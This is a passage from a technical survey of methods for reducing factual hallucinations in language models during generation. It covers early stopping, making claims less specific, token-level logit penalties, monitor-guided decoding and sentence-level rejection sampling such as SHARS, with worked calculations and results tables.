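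More recent work trains models to stop or omit claims on their own. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) split a model's draft into fragments and have a larger model check them against a reference answer. For biographies, where they treat the fragments as independent, they delete the wrong ones. For mathematics, code and medical explanations, they replace the first wrong fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here". They then fine-tune the model on the edited answers, so it needs no detector in use.

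For a Llama-3-70B model trained on all four domains, the share of correct fragments rose from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning to 87%, but the answers contained on average only 25% of the fragments that a full answer needs. In the abstract, completeness is 53% of the level reached with ordinary fine-tuning, which matches the 25% if that level was about 47%. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trimmed ordinary answers from the end until they were as short on average as the new model's answers. In most cases the trimmed answers had a lower combined score for correctness and completeness, so the improvement came from choosing what to leave out as well as from writing less.

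They also tested warnings, where the model writes the full solution but marks the first doubtful fragment and everything after it as "Uncertain". The unmarked part was about as accurate as the shortened answers, and the whole text was about as complete as with ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence for warnings in step-by-step work, where a programmer can inspect the marked lines. They didn't test warnings on biographies, because the model could keep adding uncertain statements indefinitely.

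In a separate test, GPT-5 compared answers from one of the trained models with those of the original Llama-3-70B. It chose the trained model's answers 66% of the time for biographies, but only 42 to 45% of the time in the other three domains. This may be because a biography is still useful with fewer facts, while a solution that ends in "Unsure from here" can lack the result the user wanted.

### Making the claim less specific

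The system can also replace the claim with a vaguer one. In Ellingsen's biography, it could write "born in the early twentieth century", which is true and still informative. The vaguer claim must be broad enough to include the truth. Changing "1931" to "the 1930s" would leave the claim false.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply this to finished answers:

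1. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below the confidence threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim at all.
3. It states its confidence in every version.
4. The system keeps the most specific version that exceeds the threshold.
5. The model merges the selected claims into a text.

They compared making low-confidence claims less specific with deleting them, using GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models. For each method, they plotted the error rate against the share of information that remained and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. Making claims less specific reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact compared with deletion. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%. Asking a model to revise its whole answer by removing or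 softening uncertain claims gave an error rate 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on LongFact, with the same amount of information left.

The method relies on the model's own confidence, so it leaves confident errors unchanged. A streaming detector could supply the flag instead, but it would also have to score the less specific versions, since a flag on "1931" doesn't show whether "the 1930s" is safe. Goren and colleagues report that human and model judges generally preferred the less specific answers to the originals. For high-stakes uses, they recommend telling readers where the system has reduced the detail.

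### When a partial answer is worse than none

Leaving out a true claim is relatively harmless if readers don't draw conclusions from its absence. If a biography omits a birth year, for example, readers just don't learn when the person was born. But if someone asks which of their medicines interact with a new prescription, they will probably assume that any medicine missing from the list is safe.

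Suppose the model correctly lists all ten interactions and the detector has a 10% false positive rate. Leaving out flagged claims then removes at least one real interaction in 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stopping at the first flag delivers an average of 5.9 of the ten. The shortened list has 100% factual precision, yet a patient who relies on it could be harmed. Spataru and colleagues suggest early stopping where false information does more harm than missing information, and give medical advice as an example. That is reasonable for a general explanation of a disease, but when an interaction is missing from a list, the reader is led to believe it doesn't exist.

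The same problem arises with exceptions and instructions. If a system deletes "unless you have kidney disease" from advice about a dose, the remaining sentence may be dangerous for some readers. Stopping after "The drug is usually safe" has the same effect if the next sentence would have listed who shouldn't take it. Deleting the fourth of six steps in a repair guide leaves instructions that look complete.

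For answers like these, the system should keep the flagged item with a warning beside it, or hold the answer back until a slower check confirms or rejects the item. A general note that the list may be incomplete is a poor substitute, because it doesn't tell the patient which medicine to ask about. If neither a warning nor a further check is possible, the system should decline to give the list and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

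## Blocking or replacing single tokens before they are written

Stopping and omission remove a claim that the model has already written. A system can also act earlier, while the model is choosing its next token, by steering it away from tokens that would make the claim false.

### Penalties on candidate tokens

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Subtracting a penalty λ from a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by e^(−λ).

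In the Ellingsen biography, the candidates after "born in Bergen in 19" are "31" (0.4), the correct "13" (0.3), "12" (0.2) and "21" (0.1). A penalty of 2 multiplies the weight of "31" by 0.135, cutting it from 0.4 to 0.054. Dividing each weight by the new total of 0.654 gives "31" a probability of 8%, "13" 46%, "12" 31% and "21" 15%. A penalty of 10 would in practice block "31". With a small penalty, a token flagged by the detector can still be the most likely choice if its initial probability is high enough. If "31" started at 97%, a penalty of 2 would leave it at 81%.

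If the system gives the same penalty to every candidate it has checked, their probabilities relative to one another don't change. The penalty only makes the model more likely to choose a lower-ranked token, which the detector never checked.

With the probe of Obeso and colleagues, the system has to run each candidate token through the model before the probe can score it. *TruthPrInt* (2025), a method for models that describe images, instead reads the hidden state of the token just before an object's name. This gives an early warning, but the hidden state is the same for every candidate, so it can't show which one to block.

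### LettucePrevent and its rule for numbers

Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that penalises candidates when the model is answering from supplied documents. An article about it, *LettucePrevent* (2026), gives four steps for each new token:

1. Take the k most probable candidates.
2. Have a detector judge each one against the source and the text so far.
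3. Subtract a large penalty from the logits of those that would lead to a hallucination.
4. Sample the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

To save time, the system accepts the model's choice without running the detector if the most probable candidate's probability exceeds a setting called the skip threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would check "31" at a probability of 0.4 but not at 0.97, so a wrong token with a high enough probability would go unchecked.

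The system's simpler detector is a fixed rule that rejects any number written in digits if it doesn't appear in the source. Beccard tested it on 942 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth.

| Model | Unsupported numbers without the rule | With the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 | 23 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 157 | 22 | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71 | 25 | 65% |

The rule added less than 10% to the running time. The table leaves out numbers written as words, which the rule doesn't check and which some models use instead of digits. With those included, the reduction was between 52% and 65%.

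The rule should also have blocked the remaining 22 to 25 errors. *LettucePrevent* suggests that beam search let them back in. Beam search develops several versions of the text in parallel, here four, and keeps the most probable one. A number penalised in one version can return through another. The skip threshold may also have let errors through, since the article's sample code for the number rule sets it at 0.9.

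Even when the rule works as intended, it checks only whether a number occurs somewhere in the source. The article's sample source gives revenue of 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022. The rule would accept "revenue in 2022 was 2400 million", which is false, and block the correct statement that revenue grew by 29%, because "29" isn't in the source. The rule therefore suits summaries that copy figures but not answers that calculate them. Likewise, the error counts show that fewer unsupported numbers appeared, but not how often the model wrote the right number instead.

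### A trained detector inside the generation loop

Beccard trained a detector with 68 million parameters to catch non-numerical errors. It is causal, meaning that its score for a token depends only on that token and the text before it. The score is therefore the same in partial and complete text, unlike scores from detectors such as *LettuceDetect*, which read a finished answer in both directions. One pass over a labelled answer also trains a causal detector on every partial version of that answer.

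Beccard tested this detector on 450 RAGTruth prompts, with *LettuceDetect* counting the hallucinated spans in the finished texts.

| Model | Skip threshold | Spans without the detector | With the detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.99 | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% |

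Weak detection limits all three results. On partial text, the detector had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.36 for *LettuceDetect*, and its recall was at most 44%, so it missed more than half of the hallucinated tokens. If the F1 score and recall come from the same setting, its precision was about 35%. About two out of three flags would then fall on acceptable tokens and push the model towards words it had ranked lower.

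Beccard attributes the difference between the models mainly to their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer may split "1931" into "19" and "31", and another into "193" and "1". The detector was trained on text split by the Llama-3.1 tokenizer, so another model's tokens can end at places where the detector never had to judge a text during training. *LettucePrevent* describes Llama-2 as the model whose token boundaries match those in the training text. This explanation is doubtful, because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is much closer to Mistral's than to Llama-3.1's 128,000. Llama-2 was also the only model for which the system checked every token, at more than eight times the normal running time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of more frequent checking.

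The hallucination counts are uncertain because they come from another automatic detector. That detector flagged more hallucinations in Llama-2's output than in Mistral's, while RAGTruth's human annotators marked more in Mistral's.

### Monitoring Decoding

A skip threshold relies on confident tokens usually being true. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, are concerned, however, that a model may give a false token such a high probability that it repeats the error every time it answers, so they have a larger model from the same family check the text three tokens at a time.

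The monitor divides each token's probability under the larger model by its probability under the smaller one. It rejects the three tokens if the weighted average of their ratios is below a threshold. Earlier tokens get slightly more weight, but in a long text the weights are almost equal.

Suppose the smaller model writes "in", "19" and "31" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, and the larger one gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.04. The ratios of the larger model's probabilities to the smaller one's are 1, 1 and 0.1, which average 0.70. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the group. But a high ratio for one token can offset a low ratio for another. If the smaller model had given "in" a probability of 0.6 and the larger one 0.9, the ratio for that token would be 1.5, the average would be 0.87, and the false year would pass.

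When the monitor rejects a group, the system searches for a replacement:

1. Take the smaller model's two most probable tokens at the start of the group.
2. Extend each of them with its two most probable next tokens, which gives four paths, and keep the two that the monitor scores highest.
3. Extend those two in the same way, and keep the best of the four resulting paths.

The search can find "13" because it is the second most probable token to follow "19". If Ellingsen had been born in 1912, the search would miss the answer, because "12" ranks third.

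Chang and colleagues compared this with sampling four whole answers and asking the model to pick the most consistent one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | One ordinary answer | Best of four whole answers | Monitoring Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 64.8 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 72.4 | 73.7 | 80.8 |
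| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 54.0 | 54.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 24.2 | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 81.4 | 73.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 60.9 | 49.6 | 79.9 |

Monitoring Decoding did better in all six comparisons. In a timing test with eight samples, it took less than half as long per token as choosing among whole answers. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

Chang and colleagues don't report how well the larger monitor models answer by themselves. The monitors had 27 or 70 billion parameters, and an operator who can run a model of that size as a monitor could also use it to write the answer. Part of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from the larger model's knowledge and not from revising tokens selectively.

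In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) trained an entailment model to judge unfinished text and used it to guide Llama-3.2-3B as it wrote summaries. The guided model was as faithful to the source as the 8B model from the same family, took about as long and used half the memory.

Chang and colleagues also argue that a few critical tokens cause most hallucinations. Their figures only partly support this, because the system regenerated between 10% and 39% of tokens, depending on the model and test. It regenerated 27% for Llama-2 on TriviaQA.

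### Evidence from models that describe images

Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image. Because the image serves as a source, these errors are more like statements that a document doesn't support than like a false date recalled from memory.

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) trained a detector that reads the model's hidden states and the attention between its output, the question and parts of the image. A streaming variant uses only the text so far. When a word scores above the threshold, the system deletes it, bans the first token of that word at that position and lets the model choose again. This cut hallucinated objects by up to 55% and added 6% to the running time. The captions did not get worse on SPICE, which compares them with captions written by people. They scored 0.222 with the detector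 and 0.214 without it.

Banning a word's first token works well for objects, because "dog" and "frisbee" usually start with different tokens. It would fail for Ellingsen's birth year, because the first token of "1931" is "19", and banning it also rules out 1913.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, studied when to intervene. They started from contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time on a distorted input, such as a blurred image, and uses the difference between the two runs to adjust each logit:

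adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the original input − α × logit with the distorted input

Suppose α is 1 and the picture contains a dog but no frisbee. With the clear image, "dog" has a logit of 2.0 and "frisbee" 2.2, so the model would probably write "frisbee". With the blurred image, the logits are 0.5 and 2.0. The adjusted values are 3.5 for "dog" and 2.4 for "frisbee". "Dog" now ranks higher because blurring the image lowers its logit much more than it lowers the logit for "frisbee".

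Applying this adjustment at every token can spoil correct text. HALMES therefore switches it on only when a small network finds warning signs in the model's attention over the preceding tokens, such as the more diffuse attention that tends to precede a hallucinated object. The adjustment starts when the risk score stays above a high threshold and ends when the score stays below a lower one, so brief fluctuations don't switch it on or off.

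The adjustment was active for about 70% of tokens. To check whether the timing mattered, Hu and colleagues also switched it on at random and in a fixed cycle for the same share of tokens. The table averages results from five versions of contrastive decoding on 100 images.

| When the adjustment is active | Mentioned objects that aren't in the image | Captions with at least one such object | Real objects that the caption mentions |
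|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Always | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| At random, 70% of tokens | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| In a fixed cycle, 70% of tokens | 14.7% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When HALMES detects risk | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

HALMES reduced errors without making the captions less complete. On larger tests, it fairly consistently did better than applying contrastive decoding at every token, but it did not consistently do better than no intervention. On 300 images from AMBER, another test of image descriptions, Qwen3VL-8B hallucinated an object in 35 to 36% of its descriptions without intervention and in 37 to 40% with the five versions of HALMES. InternVL3.5-8B did better with four of the five versions than without intervention.

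The warning signs may also partly reflect how far the caption has progressed. *HaloProbe* reports that differences in attention between real and hallucinated objects can reverse once the analysis accounts for token position and repeated objects. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that many detectors rely on token position to some degree, and that these can drop to nearly chance level when position is no longer informative. The random and cyclic controls don't rule this out for HALMES. Switching the adjustment on after a fixed number of words would be a useful further control.

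The detector also needs training for each model. When Hu and colleagues trained it on InternVL and used it on Qwen, the false positive rate rose from 13% to 34%.

### When one token is too small a unit

Changing a single token helps only if the model can still continue truthfully from the words before it. Suppose Ellingsen never won an award and the text so far is "In 1950 she won the". Any award the model names next will be false, so blocking individual names doesn't help. The error is the word "won", which may have looked harmless when the model wrote it. The same problem occurs with the prime number questions of Zhang and colleagues once the model has begun its answer with "No". Replacing "No" would help, but the system would have to recognise the error before the model gives any reason for its answer.

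A token can also become false because of what follows. "Revenue was 2400 million" agrees with the source in the earlier example until the model adds "in 2022". RAGTruth's annotators marked finished answers, so a detector trained on their labels may learn to flag "2400" even when the sentence could still end correctly. *LettucePrevent* notes that no known collection of document-based answers has labels for partial text.

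Even if the error is confined to one token, the next candidate may also be false. Suppose the detector checks all four candidates for Ellingsen's birth year. Each false one has a 70% chance of being blocked and the true one a 10% chance, independently of the others. The model then picks from the remaining candidates. The table compares this with letting the model write a year and omitting it if the detector flags it.

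| Out of 100 biographies | True year | False year | No year, or all four candidates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Omit a flagged year | 27 | 21 | 52 |
| Block flagged candidates | 62 | 35 | 3 |

Blocking gives 35 more true years than omission, which is more than twice as many, but also 14 more false ones. Those false years have all passed the detector, so running it again won't find them. Omission is better if a false year does more than 2.5 times (35 / 14) as much harm as a true year does good. This calculation may overstate the benefit of blocking, because a detector tested on text generated without blocking could be worse at comparing four years that all fit the sentence.

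The scoring rule in *Token-Guard* (Zhu et al.) can rank a false token above a correct one. Each candidate's score is 0.6 times the similarity between its hidden state and the average of the earlier hidden states, plus 0.4 times its probability. Candidates that score below 0.4 are rejected. Suppose "31" would complete a false year and "13" the correct one, both have a similarity of 0.8, and their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Then "31" scores 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 and "13" scores 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, so both pass and the false year ranks higher.

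The full system therefore also judges longer segments. It keeps those that score above 0.75, discards those below 0.55, and revises the others by rewriting the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 overlap with the reference answers on seven tests rose from 28 to 51, while the best competing method reached 35. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from checking tokens, because the system also uses special prompts, combines segments into new answers and can reply that it cannot answer.

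For detectors that can judge partial text, *PrefixNLI* proposes checking at the boundaries between units of meaning instead of after every token, because judgements should be more reliable there. In the biography, one such boundary falls after "born in Bergen in 1931", when the claim is complete and the system can still replace the whole phrase.

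## Rewinding and resampling a sentence

Rewinding and resampling can replace a whole flagged sentence. Unlike a replacement token, the new sentence doesn't have to fit the words that came before the error in the old one.

### The procedure

1. Save a checkpoint at the end of the last accepted sentence. It records the position in the token sequence and any running total that the detector keeps.
2. Let the model write the next sentence into the buffer.
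3. Score the sentence. A streaming detector can do this token by token and end the draw at the first flag.
4. If nothing crosses the threshold, accept the sentence, show it to the reader and move the checkpoint to its end.
5. Otherwise, delete everything after the checkpoint. Keep a copy of the rejected sentence outside the prefix, so that the software can recognise it if the model writes it again.
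6. Change something so that the next draw differs, and return to step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rejected draws, say three, use a fallback.

If the detector still flags a sentence when the resampling limit is reached, the usual fallback is to omit the sentence and go on to the next one. If later text depends on it, as in a calculation, the system should stop or look for evidence instead. Delivering the version with the lowest hallucination score is a poor choice unless it carries a warning, because the detector flagged that version too. When several sentences in a row reach the limit, the model probably doesn't know the topic, and the system should end the answer or abstain.

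### The stored attention state

Generation software stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the prefix. This KV cache saves the model from processing the whole prefix again at each step. Each entry depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the first 200 entries are still correct when the software rewinds to token 200, and it only has to delete the later ones. If it deleted the words but left their entries in place, the model would go on using the rejected sentence. The software also needs the next-token probabilities after token 200, which it can save in advance or recompute by running token 200 through the model again.

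Some models have recurrent layers, which compress the prefix into a fixed-size state and overwrite it at each step. The system can't trim this state, so it has to save a copy at every checkpoint. Users of a commercial API can't access the model's internal state. They have to resend the prompt with the accepted text, which works only if the API lets the model continue from that text.

### Making the next draw differ

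A model that always picks the most probable token will write the same sentence again after a rewind. Random sampling may not help much. If "31" has a probability of 0.97 after "born in Bergen in 19", the model needs an average of 33 draws to produce a different token there.

One remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. At temperature 2, the software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the other three years have 0.01 each, "31" falls from 97% to 77% and each of the others rises to 8%. The year now changes in 23% of draws, but only a third of those changes produce 1913. The higher temperature also applies to every other word in the sentence, including those that were already correct.

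Sampling with more randomness can greatly reduce accuracy. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' most probable answers to TriviaQA questions with answers sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 26% of the most probable answers and 53% of the sampled ones. For the original Llama-7B, the figures were 43% and 77%. REAL sampling (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces randomness when it predicts a hallucination, by letting the model choose from fewer of the most probable tokens. That may suit the first draw, but it makes a second draw more likely to repeat the first.

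The system can also rewind further, for instance to the start of the paragraph, or add a temporary instruction such as "Do not mention her year of birth". The instruction steers the model to a different topic without making the rest of the sentence more random, but the system has to know which claim the detector flagged in order to write it.

### How much text to draw at a time

Rejecting a short passage discards less text, but a longer passage is more likely to contain complete claims for the detector to check. In the running example, each entity passes with probability 0.84, so a passage of n entities passes with probability 0.84ⁿ if the errors are independent, and the amount of discarded text grows quickly with passage length.

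| Entities in the passage | Chance of passing | Entities written per entity kept, if the check comes at the end | The same, if the draw ends at the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (a sentence) | 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 (two sentences) | 25% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 (a paragraph) | 3% | 33 | 9.9 |

A sentence is usually the best unit to resample because it takes little computation to regenerate and contains complete claims. A streaming detector reduces the computation needed to resample longer passages, but with whole paragraphs the model still generates about ten times as much text as it keeps.

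Rejection also favours sentences that contain fewer claims. Suppose half of the model's drafts contain one entity and half contain six. The one-entity drafts pass 84% of the time and the six-entity drafts 35%, so 71% of accepted sentences contain one entity. The average falls from 3.5 entities per sentence to 2.5, even without an instruction to give less detail.

### The share of accepted passages that are false

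Suppose each passage makes one claim. A draw is false with probability e, and the detector flags false draws with probability r, its recall, and true draws with probability f, its false positive rate. A draw passes if it is false and missed, which has probability e(1 − r), or true and unflagged, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − f). If the system redraws until something passes,

share of accepted passages that are false = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

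The denominator is the chance that a draw passes, so the average number of draws is its reciprocal. With r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and e = 0.3, the share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63) = 12.5%, and the average is 1 / 0.72 ≈ 1.4 draws.

| False draws (e) | False among accepted passages | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 12.5% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 44% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 86% | 3.0 |
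| 100% | 100% | 3.3 |

Accepting a passage multiplies the odds that it is false by (1 − r) / (1 − f), which is a third here. At e = 0.3, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.14. At e = 0.95, they fall from 19 to 6.3, so 86% of accepted passages are still false.

This factor doesn't depend on the number of draws, because the detector checks each passage once, whether it passes on the first draw or the third. For a given e, resampling therefore leaves the same share of false text as omission, but it fills the gap that omission would leave.

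Resampling at a higher temperature can cancel the gain because it raises the error rate e. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were false 53% of the time. This detector would reduce that to 27%, but the model's most probable answers were false only 26% of the time without any detector.

The formula also treats each verdict as independent, but a probe always gives the same score to the same words after the same prefix. Rewinding only to "born in Bergen in 19" and redrawing until a year passes the probe therefore has the same effect as blocking the flagged years. That gave 62 true years in 100 in the earlier calculation, while the formula predicts 56.

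### Why the number of retries needs a limit

Real answers mix familiar and obscure topics, and sentences on obscure topics use most of the retries. Suppose 80 of 100 sentences are on familiar topics, where 10% of draws are false, and 20 are on obscure topics, where 95% of draws are false. The system omits a sentence if no draw passes the detector.

| Maximum draws | True sentences delivered | False sentences delivered | False share |
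|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain omission) | 65.7 | 8.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 76.7 | 12.3 | 14% |
| 3 | 78.7 | 14.9 | 16% |
| No limit | 79.9 | 20.1 | 20% |

The second draw adds 11 true sentences and about 4 false ones. The third adds 2.1 true and 2.6 false, so it does more harm than good if a false sentence is as bad as a true one is good. With no limit on draws, the share of false sentences is nearly twice what it is with omission. Omission leaves most of the obscure sentences blank, while resampling fills them with text that is usually false.

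Each rejection also makes it more likely that the sentence is on an obscure topic. The chance is 20% before any draw, 51% after one rejection, 81% after two and 95% after three. Abstaining after repeated rejections therefore makes sense even if no single flag is reliable.

### What resampling can't correct

If the model never learned Ellingsen's year of birth, every draw is a guess, and resampling gives wrong guesses more chances to get past the detector. If every draw is false and the detector has 70% recall, a single draw passes 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

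Resampling helps most when the model answers correctly in some samples. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selected training questions by sampling eight answers to each and keeping the questions that the model answered correctly in some samples but not all. An operator could use the same test to see which questions are worth resampling. If six of the eight answers were correct, resampling with the detector above would lower the share of false answers from 25% to 10%. If one were correct, the share would fall only from 88% to 70%.

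Models also make errors about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on picking the scientist who matched a full description. The models still made many errors when they could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Resampling could correct such an error if the model sometimes compares the scientists with the description properly, but not if the same misleading association causes the error in every sample.

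The errors that survive resampling are mostly those the detector is bad at finding. Suppose two thirds of the false sentences sampled contain wrong dates, which the detector flags 95% of the time, and one third contain false relations, such as the teacher Ellingsen never met, which it flags 20% of the time. Its overall recall is 70%. Among the false sentences that pass, 89% contain a false relation, up from 33% before filtering. An operator therefore needs human labels, or a check that works differently from the detector, to evaluate a resampling system.

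### CLAP's rule for redrawing whole answers

Suresh and colleagues tested one redraw followed by abstention on short questions. Their detector, called CLAP, reads the hidden states from all the model's layers at the last token of a finished answer. The rule has five steps:

1. Generate the most probable answer.
2. Classify it with CLAP, and deliver it if CLAP doesn't flag it.
3. If CLAP flags it, generate another answer, either by random sampling or with DoLa, a method that adjusts token probabilities by contrasting the model's last layer with earlier ones.
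4. Classify the new answer, and deliver it if it passes.
5. Abstain if CLAP flags both.

The table averages results for Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, all from 2023, on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require reasoning. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Rule | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 | Abstentions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
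| Always give the first answer | 42.1 | 57.9 | 0 |
| Abstain if CLAP flags the first answer | 33.4 | 15.1 | 51.5 |
| Redraw at random, abstain if flagged again | 38.9 | 22.9 | 38.3 |
| Redraw with DoLa, abstain if flagged again | 48.3 | 24.7 | 27.0 |

Compared with immediate abstention, the random redraw added 5.5 correct answers and 7.7 wrong ones. That means 58% of the added answers were wrong, compared with 31% of first answers that passed the detector. The formula predicts this higher error rate when the detector has already flagged the first answer and new draws are more often false. The redraw method mattered a great deal, since DoLa added 14.9 correct answers and 9.6 wrong ones.

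Without the final abstention, a random redraw raised the share of correct answers only from 42.1% to 42.7%. Applying DoLa only to flagged answers gave 53.8%, compared with 49.1% for applying it to every question, because DoLa also makes some correct answers wrong.

A detector's accuracy also depends on which answers it was trained on. CLAP's AUC on sampled answers from Llama-7B was 0.74 when Suresh and colleagues trained it only on the most probable answers, and 0.90 when they added sampled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain was smaller, from 0.70 to 0.75. An operator who resamples should therefore include resampled answers in the detector's training data. None of these tests covered long text, where the system would have to judge one sentence among many.

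### SHARS

*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies resampling most directly to long answers. Its method, segment-wise hallucination rejection sampling (SHARS), can use any detector to reject segments during generation and needs no search engine or database. The abstract reports substantially fewer hallucinations with as much information or more. The details and figures below come from an unofficial summary on Papernotes and are provisional until checked against the paper.

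SHARS works one sentence at a time. Its detector, HalluSE, measures semantic entropy, but it does so for each fact:

1. The model breaks the sentence into pairs of an entity and a claim about it, such as "Marta Ellingsen, Norwegian botanist" and "born in 1931".
2. It writes several questions about each claim, worded so that the expected answer is clear.
3. It answers each question several times, listing all valid answers each time.
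4. The system computes the semantic entropy of the answers to each question and averages it across the questions. If the average exceeds a threshold, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Naming the entity prevents questions like "When was she born?", where "she" could be anyone. Listing all valid answers prevents another false alarm. If Ellingsen studied both mosses and lichens, some answers might name only mosses and others only lichens, so the entropy would be high even though both are true.

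*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, and divides the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of answers. The ten answers about Ellingsen's birth year, with an entropy of 1.28, would score 1.28 / 2.30 = 0.56. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which four of five answers agree, for an unnormalised entropy of 0.50, and warns that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy. A system that raises the temperature for a redraw should therefore leave the detector's own temperature unchanged, or the detector will needlessly reject more of the new sentences.

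The score depends on the question, not on the draft's answer. A draft with the true year, 1913, leads to the same question as one with 1931, and so to the same entropy. Suresh and colleagues raise this objection to consistency checks in general, because such checks measure whether the model's answers to a prompt can be trusted but can't pick out the correct ones. Redrawing the year therefore won't get the sentence past HalluSE. A sentence passes when it states facts on which the model's answers agree. If the model answers 1931 every time, the entropy is zero and the false year passes.

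SHARS keeps a sentence if all of its claims pass and discards it if none do. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from the list of claims that passed. According to Papernotes, this worked better for small and medium-sized models than having them delete the flagged parts of the original.

After rejecting a sentence, SHARS temporarily keeps it in the prefix while the model writes the next one, a strategy called Following. A model that has just given a birth year will normally move on to something else, but it might give the year again if the sentence were removed immediately. HalluSE samples its answers without the rejected sentence in the prompt. With Following, the next sentence may build on the error, for example by giving Ellingsen's age in 1940.

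Keeping the rejected sentence in context while the model generates a replacement also complicates the rewind. The replacement's cache entries depend on the rejected sentence, so they are incorrect if the system deletes only the rejected sentence's entries. To remove the rejected sentence's influence on later text, the system has to delete the entries for both sentences and process the replacement again directly after the checkpoint.

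SHARS stops when the model ends the text, when the text reaches a token limit, or after a set number of consecutive sentences in which every claim failed. If those failures come at the start, SHARS abstains, and if they come later, it returns the sentences accepted so far.

### What SHARS's results and ablations show

Papernotes gives results for Qwen3-32B on FactScore, which checks claims in biographies. Factual precision was 52.4% with ordinary generation, 63.2% with the best competing method, and 73.5% and 78.4% with two settings of SHARS. The attempt rate fell from 99.5% to 92.9% and 82.4% with those two settings, respectively, but the answers contained more supported facts on average.

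Abstaining on hard questions raises precision by itself, but it can't explain the whole gain. Suppose all answers make the same number of claims, and every claim in the answers that SHARS withheld would have been false. Removing those answers would raise the precision of ordinary generation to 56.1% at the first setting's attempt rate and 63.3% at the second's. At least 17 of the 21 points gained at the first setting, and at least 15 of the 26 at the second, must then come from something else.

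The detector, HalluSE, is not especially accurate, with an AUC of 0.73 on biographies, compared with 0.66 for the usual form of semantic entropy. Raising precision from 52.4% to 73.5% cuts the odds of a false claim by a factor of 2.5. Under the normal-curve assumption used for the LoRA probe, a detector with this AUC would have to reject about half of all true claims to achieve that reduction. The estimate is rough, since rewriting and changes of subject also affect precision, but it suggests that SHARS can tolerate many false alarms because it keeps sampling more sentences from the model.

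Replacing HalluSE with plain token entropy still gave a precision of 70.1%. Papernotes takes this as evidence that rejecting sentence by sentence is effective in itself. This is hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' finding that token entropy can't tell true claims from false ones in long answers. Papernotes also gives no attempt rate for this version, so some of the gain may come from abstention.

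The ablations vary two choices: how SHARS gets a different sentence after a rejection, and what it does with mixed sentences.

| After a rejection | Mixed sentences | Attempt rate | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Rewrite | 91.8% | 69.4% |
| Sample at a higher temperature | Rewrite | 95.6% | 64.8% |
| Following | Discard | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| Sample at a higher temperature | Discard | 40.1% | 76.2% |

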